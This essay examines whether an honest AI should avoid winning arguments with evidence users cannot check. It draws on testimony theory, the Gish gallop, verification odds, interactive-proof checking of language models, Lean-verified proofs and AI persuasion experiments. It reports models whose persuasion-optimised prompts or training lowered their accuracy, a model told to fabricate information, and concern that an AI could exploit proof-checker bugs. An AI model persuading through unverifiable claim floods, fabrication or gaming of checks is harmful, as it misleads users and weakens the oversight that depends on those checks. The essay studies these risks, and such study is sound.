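# Should an honest AI avoid winning arguments on evidence the user cannot check?

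## What it means to win on evidence the listener cannot check

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can argue for a conclusion at length in seconds, with links for many of their sentences. Readers often have only a few minutes and no training in the subject, so they can be persuaded after checking little or none of the evidence. Whether an honest speaker may persuade people this way, even with claims that are all true, is partly an old question about taking other people's word for things. AI systems add a new difficulty because they can cite sources faster than anyone can read them.

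### One conversation, two versions

In an invented case, a user tells an AI system that they doubt their town should adopt a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. They worry it would keep shoppers away.

In version A, the AI answers with about thirty factual claims and a dozen citations. The claims cover traffic before and after charging in several cities, bus delays, air pollution, shop takings, the running costs of the cameras, and which income groups pay most. The links lead to council web pages and economics journals, and a couple are behind a paywall. The user reads most of the reply, opens none of the links, and says they now support the charge.

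In version B, the AI says the town's latest traffic survey shows that four in ten cars entering the centre in the morning peak drive through without stopping, so they bring the shops no business. It adds that takings held steady in a nearby town of similar size after it introduced a charge, and that the council's draft scheme would spend the revenue on buses. The AI links to the survey, which is a single table. The user opens it, finds the row, and changes their mind too.

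Everything in both versions is accurate, and the cited pages support what the AI attributes to them.

The numbers are realistic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and skilled humans tried to persuade people by text on UK policy questions. When instructed to persuade by providing information, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when held to human message lengths and writing speeds. Elite competitive debaters made roughly three without coaching, judging by the report that coaching added 1.6 claims, or 54%. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and began answering in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So version B's claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims a speaker makes in a conversation) is about that of a very good human arguer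 in a text chat, and version A's is closer to that of an AI asked to persuade with facts. Higher claim density was also associated with greater persuasion in these experiments.

Version A gave the user more true information than version B did, and a transport planner would probably prefer it, but the user would struggle to check it all. They could have opened any of the free links, but at five minutes a claim, checking thirty claims would take two and a half hours, and they might not be able to check the journal articles at all. Suppose the user can or will check only two or three claims before making up their mind. In version B, that is enough to check the claim without which the conclusion loses most of its support. In version A, it covers at most a tenth of the claims, and the user may not be able to tell which ones matter most.

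### Telling and arguing

The unease about A comes from the kind of reason the user ends up with. One kind is testimony, which means telling someone that something is so as a reason for them to believe it. Directions from a passer-by are testimony, and so is evidence given in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts hearing a match result from a friend who is a highly reliable sports reporter with hearing it from a stranger. The friend's word clearly justifies belief, but theories of testimony disagree about whether the stranger's does.

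Someone who argues, rather than just telling, ought to offer considerations that bear on the conclusion no matter who states them, and the listener ought to weigh them. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2023), a paper on what fiction can teach, Brick describes the difference: telling relies on the listener's ability to recognise trustworthy informants, while showing relies on their ability to respond to reasons.

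The distinction also affects who is responsible for the listener's belief. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) distinguishes influencing the evidence available to a listener from inviting the listener's trust. Someone who only supplies evidence leaves the listener responsible for the conclusion, whereas a speaker who tells the listener something takes on part of that responsibility. If somebody later challenges the belief, the listener may demand a reason from the speaker. Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, likewise holds that an utterance becomes a reason to believe because the speaker openly assumes responsibility for its truth.

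Version B's table is close to a pure case of arguing, because once the user has the row of figures, it hardly matters that an AI pointed to it. Version A also looks like arguing, if anything more so, given its dozen citations. But the user has not weighed the evidence in those citations, only accepted that it exists and supports what the AI says it supports. In *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, a chapter written in 1985, Govier says that an audience that cannot appraise the premises for itself has to rely on the arguer's statement that they are true, so the arguer's trustworthiness becomes relevant to whether the audience should accept them. For this user, then, even an argument with thirty premises may rest entirely on the AI's testimony.

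Philosophers call the user's position epistemic dependence, which means having to rely on what others know because one cannot gather or judge the evidence oneself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. The user is in much the same position with version A, and could check most of the links individually but not the whole set.

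Some users may be unable to check the evidence even if they have time. Hardwig thought he might understand studies of how mass media affect voters, but he did not consider himself competent to judge their merits, and he could not even read the mathematics behind relativity. Many users could likewise follow a summary of an economics article on shop takings but not tell whether its method is any good. Hardwig did not think it irrational to believe experts in such cases. He thought a layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, and that this is often the best a layperson can do.

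It then matters who is speaking, in a way that it does not for the table. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) distinguishes settings where one can inspect a claim directly from testimonial settings, where one cannot, and holds that in testimonial settings the speaker's identity, position and costs are real evidence. Loi is writing about how AI systems should weigh what people tell them, but the distinction applies equally well to how people should weigh what an AI tells them. A user who cannot inspect the evidence in version A has reason to ask how reliable this AI is on transport policy, and may have very little information with which to judge.

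Version B also depends on trust. The user took two of its three claims on trust, and the table is the council's own account of its survey. The versions differ in how much trust they require and in whom. If A is objectionable, the reason may be that it presents itself as handing over evidence, which on Hinchman's account leaves the user answerable for the belief, while the user is in fact relying on the AI's word. But encyclopedia articles and doctors' leaflets work the same way, and few people think footnotes are dishonest.

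### How a language model comes to argue this way

A person who talked like version A might be showing off or trying to wear the other side down. A language model would talk that way mostly because of how its developers built it.

A model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across an enormous body of writing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. To predict that much text well, a model has to pick up many facts, and also the habits of people who use facts to argue.

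Post-training then turns the text predictor into something that answers questions. Developers usually give the model example conversations to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They also collect human ratings of alternative replies, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model until its replies score well. The raters are also listeners who can check only so much. If a rater has no time to follow up the citations, a reply that only looks well supported can get the same rating as one that is.

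In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Replies were not explicitly rewarded for containing facts, but open models under this selection made about 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation. For the commercial models in a later round, the increase was about a third of a claim and may have been due to chance. These changes are small compared with the gap between versions A and B, but they suggest that training can lead a model to make more claims without anyone having asked for it. Instructions have a much bigger effect. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to persuade with information, and fewer than ten under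 their other prompts.

The citations come from web search. Many systems can query a search engine, read the pages it returns, and attach links to the sentences they write. A link shows the user where to look, but the user still has to read the page and judge whether it supports the sentence.

### The Gish gallop

Human debaters learned long ago that they can gain an advantage by making more claims than an opponent can answer. The best-known name for this tactic, the "Gish Gallop", comes from Scott (1994), *Debates and the Globetrotters*, an article advising scientists against debating creationists on stage. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist, then directed the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. She named the tactic after Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research, a leading creationist debater. In this format, the creationist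 could talk for 45 minutes or an hour, producing "torrents of error" that no opponent could hope to refute in the time left.

In one of Scott's examples, a creationist remarks that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, has said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The remark takes one sentence, but the opponent must then explain, to an audience that may know little biology, that Gould was talking about the rate of evolution and not about whether it happens, and that a scientist's fame does not settle the question anyway. Even a debater who answers several such points loses ground, because the audience goes home wondering about the one left unanswered. The remark about Gould contains something true, but the audience will take it as evidence that evolution does not happen.

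Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, popularized the general asymmetry in 2013 with the claim that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, once spent three days fact-checking a video about COVID-19 that had taken its maker fifteen minutes. But the asymmetry doesn't always hold. A reader named Kaiser, in a comment reproduced in the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), pointed out that mathematicians can quickly refute obviously wrong proofs of famous unsolved problems. How much work checking takes depends on the claim and on who is checking, and mathematicians are quick because they are experts. A listener without the expertise does face the asymmetry, even when the claim is true. Confirming a true claim about shop takings takes the user about as much work as exposing a false one, since they have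 to do the work before they know which it is.

The term stayed mostly within debates about creationism until around 2010, when writers began to use it on other subjects, according to *Gish gallop* (2024), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins. The entry also describes a related tactic called squid ink, which uses a torrent of accurate and relevant facts. Scott's later wording also allows for the information to be true. In a 2023 newspaper column summarised by NCSE, Scott's old organisation, the galloper spews out "a ton of information, accurate or not", too much for the opponent to refute in the time available. The column ends with an example from the other side, a 1982 debate in Tucson in which the biologist Kenneth Miller used the tactic against Gish.

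Version A is closer to squid ink than to anything Gish did, because its claims are true. Real systems' claims are not always true, and in the 2026 experiments accuracy varied widely between models. Version A also lacks Gish's desire to win. An AI may produce thirty claims because such replies scored well in training, or because an operator asked for thorough answers, without anyone involved wishing to mislead the user or bury an objection.

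Scott's debates also differed from a private chat in having an opponent on stage who knew the subject and could refute at least a few of the claims. A chat usually has no one in that role, so the user has to be both audience and opponent.

Unlike Scott's formal debates, a chat with an AI has no time limit. Scott was happy to face creationists on the radio, where it was possible to interrupt and ask, "If X were true, wouldn't we expect Y?" For formal debates, Scott recommended covering only a few agreed topics, with ten minutes for a speaker, five for the reply and two for a last word. The Institute for Creation Research always turned this format down. A chat allows both interruptions and a narrow focus. The user can interrupt after any sentence, ask for the single best piece of evidence, or come back to the links next week. How much they can check then depends on their own patience and skill.

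### The restraint rule and its rival

Under the restraint rule, a proposed norm for cases like version A, an honest AI should not try to change a user's mind with evidence the user cannot check. A claim is checkable for a given listener if they could establish that it is true, or that it supports the conclusion, with the time, skill and access they have. The same thirty claims might therefore be checkable for the transport planner but not for the shopper.

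As stated, the rule concerns attempts to change minds, so it does not obviously stop an AI from answering a factual question, or from giving its opinion while saying plainly that the user would be taking its word. It is also unclear whether Version B complies. Read strictly, the rule would exclude any of B's claims that the user could not have checked, but a looser reading would allow them because B relies mostly on the table.

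Under the main alternative to the restraint rule, honesty requires only accuracy and fair selection, meaning the AI must assert only what is true and choose truths that give the user a fair picture. The number of claims is then a matter of clarity and usefulness. By this standard, B could be the worse reply if its three claims leave out something that A's thirty include, such as a city where shop takings fell after the charge came in.

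A version A that hides that city breaks both rules. If it mentions the city and gives it due weight, but the user won't open any of the links, it breaks only one of them.

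## What makes a claim checkable, and what a few checks can show

Whether version A breaks the restraint rule depends on which of its claims the user could check. A user may be unable to check a claim for several reasons, and an AI can do something about most of them.

### Why a listener may be unable to check

The user may have no access to the source, since some of version A's journal articles are behind a paywall and a shop's sales records may not be public. A user who does get hold of an article may lack the skill to judge it, as Hardwig did with the mathematics of relativity. A council's 300-page consultation report might take two evenings to read, even if it requires no special skill. And thirty claims may be more than anyone will check to settle a question about a road charge.

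Nobody has a method for checking some claims. Suppose the AI predicts that in ten years the town's shops will take in more money than they would have without the charge. Nobody can check that today, and even in ten years the best anyone could do is compare the town with similar ones.

An AI can often overcome the other obstacles. It can look for a free copy of the article, explain the method, quote the relevant paragraph of the long report, or make fewer claims. None of this helps with the forecast, which the transport planner can't check either. A strict restraint rule would therefore stop the AI from using forecasts to persuade anyone, even experts. That seems too strong, since most policy arguments depend on a forecast.

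Too many claims can also be an obstacle, even when the user might be able to check any one of them. Each added claim leaves the user less time to check the others, so whether the user can check a claim depends partly on what else the speaker has said.

### What a check can confirm

Suppose version A says that shop takings in some city rose 4% in the year after charging began, and gives a link. The user can confirm in seconds that the page exists, and can find the 4% on it in a minute or two. To find out whether the figure is right, they would need the underlying data or an independent study. Even if it is right, it might not support the conclusion about their own town. The city may have a metro, the year before may have been a recession, or the figure may include a shopping centre outside the charging zone.

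Most users will only do the quick checks, and version A passes those by design, since its cited pages support what the AI attributes to them. A user who opens two links and finds the quoted figures learns that this AI quotes accurately, which is useful, but learns little about shops.

### The odds of catching a false claim

Suppose now that a check always works, so that a user who checks a false claim finds out that it is false. If *m* of *n* claims are false and the user checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

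1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no false claim. When only one claim is false, the formula reduces to *k*/*n*.

The table uses the claim densities from the 2026 persuasion experiments: 3 for the debaters, 12 for the AI at human speed and length, and 37 for the AI without those limits.

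| Claims | False claims | Checks | Chance of catching a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 17% |
| 37 | 1 | 2 | 5% |
| 37 | 1 | 10 | 27% |
| 37 | 4 | 2 | 21% |
| 37 | 18 | 2 | 74% |

If one of 37 claims is false, a user would have to check 36 of them to have at least a 95% chance of finding it. Checking two claims is a fairly good way to expose a speaker who makes things up half the time, however many claims there are, but a poor way to find a single error in an otherwise accurate reply. That error is enough to mislead the user if the argument depends on it.

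Passing a few checks is weak evidence that all the claims are true when most remain unchecked. Suppose the user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 50% chance that all are true. If the user checks two of 37 claims and both pass, the chance that one is false drops to about 49%. If there are only three claims and two pass, it drops to 25%.

These figures assume that the user chooses which claims to check at random. A user who can tell which claim the argument depends on should check that one first, and then one check may be enough. An AI can help by identifying that claim, although a dishonest AI could point to the wrong one.

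### Chains and independent support

How much one false claim matters depends on how the claims fit together. In some arguments, each claim depends on the one before: the charge will cut traffic, less traffic will make the centre more pleasant, a more pleasant centre will draw shoppers, and those shoppers will spend more than the drivers who stay away would have. If any claim in such a chain is false, the argument fails. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them are true is 94% for a chain of three and only 47% for a chain of 37.

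Other claims support the conclusion independently. Suppose the AI cites ten towns where takings held up, and each result is twice as likely if charges are harmless to shops as if they do harm. Starting from even odds, the ten results give odds of 1,024 to 1 that charges are harmless. If one result is invented, the odds are still 512 to 1. If takings in that town actually fell, and the fall counts equally strongly against the conclusion, the odds are 256 to 1. Missing one false claim here hardly affects how confident the user should be, so a long reply of this kind deserves less suspicion than the table suggests.

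However, the ten results may be less independent than they look. If they all come from one report that counted takings wrongly, they will all be wrong. The AI may also have left out the towns where takings fell, and checking the claims it did make won't reveal that. Random checks therefore can't fully test whether the AI follows the rival to the restraint rule, which requires fair selection as well as accuracy.

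### When the listener can check only one thing

Instead of picking what to check at random, the user could let the AI choose, as version B does with its traffic survey. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) worked out when it is a good idea to give this choice to a speaker who is trying to win. In their model, the speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the facts are. Whether the listener should say yes depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. For example, a job applicant describes their record in two earlier jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of the former bosses.

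Suppose the applicant's score in each job is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire them only if the two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the applicant says and calls the first boss should hire if that score is at least 1/2, and will be wrong a quarter of the time. If the applicant chooses which boss to call and the threshold stays at 1/2, the error rate is still a quarter, because applicants offer their better reference. But if the employer raises the threshold to 2/3, the error rate falls to one in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. So letting an interested party choose the evidence can help, provided the listener then requires stronger evidence.

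Some error is unavoidable. Suppose each record is either good or bad, and only an applicant with two good records should get the job. Someone with one bad record can tell the same story as someone with two good ones, and if the employer rings the satisfied boss, the two applicants look identical. The employer may face an applicant who did well in both jobs, only in the first, or only in the second. Glazer and Rubinstein show that under any rule, the chances of a mistake for each kind of applicant add up to at least one. With two facts, though, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time overall.

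Sometimes the listener should choose at random which claim to check. Suppose a lawyer tells a judge that the two witnesses against a suspect contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. The judge can't tell from one testimony whether the two conflict. The judge does best by asking the lawyer what each witness says, then tossing a coin to decide which one to investigate. If each witness is equally likely to tell any of ten stories, a judge who released every suspect would be wrong 10% of the time. The best rule without a coin is wrong 9% of the time. The coin reduces that to 5%, because a lawyer who has misreported one witness can't know which one the judge will investigate.

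A user could copy either policy, by asking the AI for its single best piece of evidence and holding it to a high standard, or by getting the AI to commit to specific figures and then choosing one to look up. But the model assumes that the check is perfect and that the listener knows how likely the various cases are. In *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, Silva (2024) lets the listener see only a signal correlated with what the speaker knows. Whether the listener then gains anything from hearing the speaker depends on how that signal is related to the speaker's information.

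Easier checking can also make a speaker's message less informative. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models one speaker addressing many listeners who each decide whether to verify the message. Listeners are more likely to check a message that would change opinion a lot, so when checking gets easier, the speaker does best by revealing less. That result, like Glazer and Rubinstein's, is about speakers who care only about persuading, and an honest AI presumably has other aims too.

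### Questioning a model until the evidence is strong enough

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) asked when a series of small checks justifies accepting a language model's claim. They borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover without having to trust it. Developers have used similar set-ups to train models, but here the model is already trained and the verifier is a person who makes mistakes.

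The user first chooses an acceptable risk of accepting a false claim, say 5%, and starts with an evidence score of 1. In each round, they ask the model for a detail and check it. If the check fails, they reject the claim. If it passes, they divide the score by *q̄*, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would have passed. They accept the claim once the score reaches 20 (1 divided by 5%), and reject it if they run out of rounds first. Requests for explanation alone use up a round without changing the score.

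The limit *q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*) allows for human error. Here *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a properly done check, and *c* is the lowest probability that the user does the check properly. A careless user has a *q̄* closer to 1, so each pass gives them weaker evidence that the claim is true.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. One is that the user has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. A false claim passes each check with probability at most *q̄*. Passing divides its score by *q̄*, and failing sets it to zero, so the score cannot rise on average. A score that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the score needed for acceptance.

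If the claim is true and the model is honest, the user accepts it with at least a certain probability, provided the budget allows enough checks. That minimum is the product of each round's chance that the model answers adequately and the user checks correctly. If the chance is 98% per round, the minimum is 82% for ten rounds and 55% for thirty. Each extra check makes it more likely that the user rejects a false claim, but also that they reject a true one, because the model may cite the wrong record or the user may misread the right one. A longer review also tires the user, who then puts less effort into each check. Rejection therefore doesn't show that the claim is false.

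In the main example, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser asks whether a speaker called Lee can attend both of their sessions, and finds that Lee's panel starts 15 minutes before Lee's keynote ends. That one conflict is enough to reject the schedule.

Accepting a timetable is much harder. Ten sessions give a hundred requirements: one for each session's availability, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, which must not clash over a room or a speaker. If there is just one conflict, a random check finds it one time in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the organiser does nine checks in ten correctly, the timetable must pass 332 random checks to keep the risk of false acceptance to 5%. If only a fifth of the organiser's questions are random and the rest follow up on the conversation, it must pass 1,663, because the follow-ups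 don't count towards the guarantee. The organiser can make only 20 checks. The numbers are so high partly because random checks often repeat earlier ones. An organiser who never made a mistake could check each requirement once and be certain after a hundred checks.

Some claims are much easier to check than the timetable. Suppose a model says that one large grid of numbers is the product of two others. The user can check this without redoing the multiplication, by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and seeing whether the results agree. If the grid is wrong anywhere, the results disagree at least half the time, so five checks done without mistakes would miss an error at most once in 32 times. A conflict in the timetable could be in any of a hundred separate places, but each random column tests about half the grid at once.

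Zhang and colleagues work through this case using made-up but plausible figures for human error. They aim for at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong answer and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. Both targets are guaranteed only with exactly five checks. With four, the chance of accepting a wrong answer could still exceed 5%, and with six, the guaranteed chance of accepting a right answer falls below 90%. Redoing the whole multiplication once with the same calculating tool misses the 5% target, because they assume a person would do it correctly only about 94% of the time. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out checks like these.

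The congestion charge resembles the timetable more than the grid, but it is harder to check than either. Nobody can list everything that must be true for a charge to leave shops unharmed, whereas the organiser can list everything a schedule must satisfy. Without such a list, the user cannot calculate how strongly a passed check supports the claim. The guarantees also apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, and "the town should adopt a charge" may not be one.

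### Delegated checks

Users could also pool their checks. If a hundred people each checked two random claims from the same 37, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one of them hit the false one. Readers of an encyclopedia benefit from each other's checks without having to organise them, but usually only one person sees a given chatbot reply.

A listener can also delegate a check to another person, an institution or a program. Mathematicians depend on delegated checks too. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result. One remedy is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that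 a computer generally does it, and Lean is the most popular software for this.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found the proof by working with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper to read, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code is 17 million lines long. Someone who read a line every second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish, and would probably still not understand the proof.

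Within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

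They used several checkers because checkers have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unasked, but wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The community ran it on Alpöge's code.

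A valid proof may still prove something other than what its readers think. The four tests come from the Xena project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which appeared after OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers at once, nearly half of them with some Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, Xena looks at 290 theorems that came with code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. A reader who saw "Lean code attached" and assumed that it did would have been wrong, even if the code had no errors.

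The same question took up much of the experts' time when OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. They found OpenAI's formal theorem "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, and wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

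This leaves much less for people to judge. Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, and Anthropic says the only Lean code humans wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. An expert can judge whether that line states the theorem correctly without following the proof. A layperson has to trust the expert about that line, but anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checker.

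No such program exists for claims about shop takings. Software could confirm that version A's links open and that the quoted figures appear on the pages, but someone would still have to judge the studies. A second AI is the obvious candidate, though how well that works depends on the checker. Zhang and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, question a larger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku let through unchanged 15% of the wrong first answers and 67% of the right ones. On a harder exam, it let through 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so a user would have done no better by relying on its approval than by ignoring it.

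## How the number of claims changes people's minds

Unchecked claims do harm mainly by influencing people. In experiments, AI systems that make more factual claims tend to change more minds, even in chats too short for the listener to have checked many of them. Researchers have not settled why this happens, and whether it counts against version A depends partly on the reason.

### Counting claims in 91,000 conversations

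The largest set of experiments, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a stance on one issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for that stance, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average persuasive chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

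For each chat, the researchers picked one of eight prompts at random. One called for facts and evidence. Others called for stories, appeals to the listener's moral values, or careful listening before any argument (a technique called deep canvassing), and a basic prompt just called for the model to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt for facts worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

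To see whether the facts were responsible, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in more than 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769, and a version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each one for accuracy. To test the model's results, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages. Their results correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

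Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation could be anything from loose to almost perfect, but the estimate per claim is much more precise. Across all the researchers' conditions, including different models and training methods, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion. By comparison, giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.43 points.

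Listeners were randomly assigned to prompts, so we can conclude that the prompt for facts caused the extra persuasion. The figure of 0.30 points per claim is less certain, because the number of claims was not randomly assigned. A model instructed to tell stories gives fewer facts, but it also talks about different things in a different tone, and any of these differences could make it less persuasive.

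Newer models seem to make more claims even when the prompt stays the same. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the 2025 persuasion prompt on 60 of the same issues, and its chatbot made two claims per message, almost three times the 2025 average.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

The fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims in the *Science* experiments as accurate (above 50 out of 100). The share was lower where the models were most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted for facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% with the facts prompt in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in the next.

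Training had similar effects. When the researchers used their reward model to pick the most persuasive of several drafts, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not detectably change persuasion. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o made the biggest difference. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

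False claims look more like a by-product of saying a lot than the cause of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose, but it did not become more persuasive. This is weak evidence on its own, because the share rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

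The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such an AI would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who started out opposed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. A listener who checked two of this AI's claims at random would find an inaccurate one only about half the time.

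### AI against expert humans

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners and did not tell them whether a person or an AI was writing. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. AI was more persuasive than every human group, even though the best human persuaders could win £1,000.

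| Human persuaders | Opinion shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's view, and could look up what the AI would have said in their place at any point.

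When the researchers limited the AI to the coached debaters' speed and length, its lead over them disappeared (an estimated difference of 0.0 ± 1.7 points). The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one.

Listeners got the fast or the slow AI at random, so the restrictions caused the loss of 4.2 points. But the restrictions made the replies shorter and slower as well as less informative, and listeners enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood. Ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much listeners had learned fell most, by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. That suggests the loss came more from the missing information than from the slower replies.

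Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between group averages, and the groups differed in many other ways, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

The number of claims doesn't easily explain how persuasive the coached debaters were. Even after coaching, they made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Either they chose their claims better or something else they did worked.

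Each extra claim also seems to add less as the number of claims grows. Making 25 fewer claims reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim, just over half the 2025 figure. The researchers plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, which amounts to assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, the comparison between the fast and slow AI gives about 2.6 points per doubling, and going from 20 claims to 40 would add only as much as going from three to six.

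Listeners had little sense of which persuaders were unreliable. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months after the conversation. In September 2026, 2,782 of the listeners rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. By this measure, one conversation about a congestion charge would hardly affect a vote held the following year. Someone who talks to an AI about politics every week might be affected differently, but these experiments did not test that.

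### Taking out the facts

Removing the claims is another way to find out what they contribute. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this with conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why they believed it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4, which tried to talk them out of it, and rated their confidence again. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, each randomly assigned to one of eight versions of this procedure.

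In the standard version, average belief fell by 10.9 points. When the AI was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI still told people the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference, as long as it still gave facts and counterarguments. Belief still fell by 11.6 points. So for these listeners, most of the effect came from evidence and argument, whatever the AI's stated aim. The experiment doesn't show which part of the evidence mattered, because the instruction that removed facts also removed sources and counterarguments.

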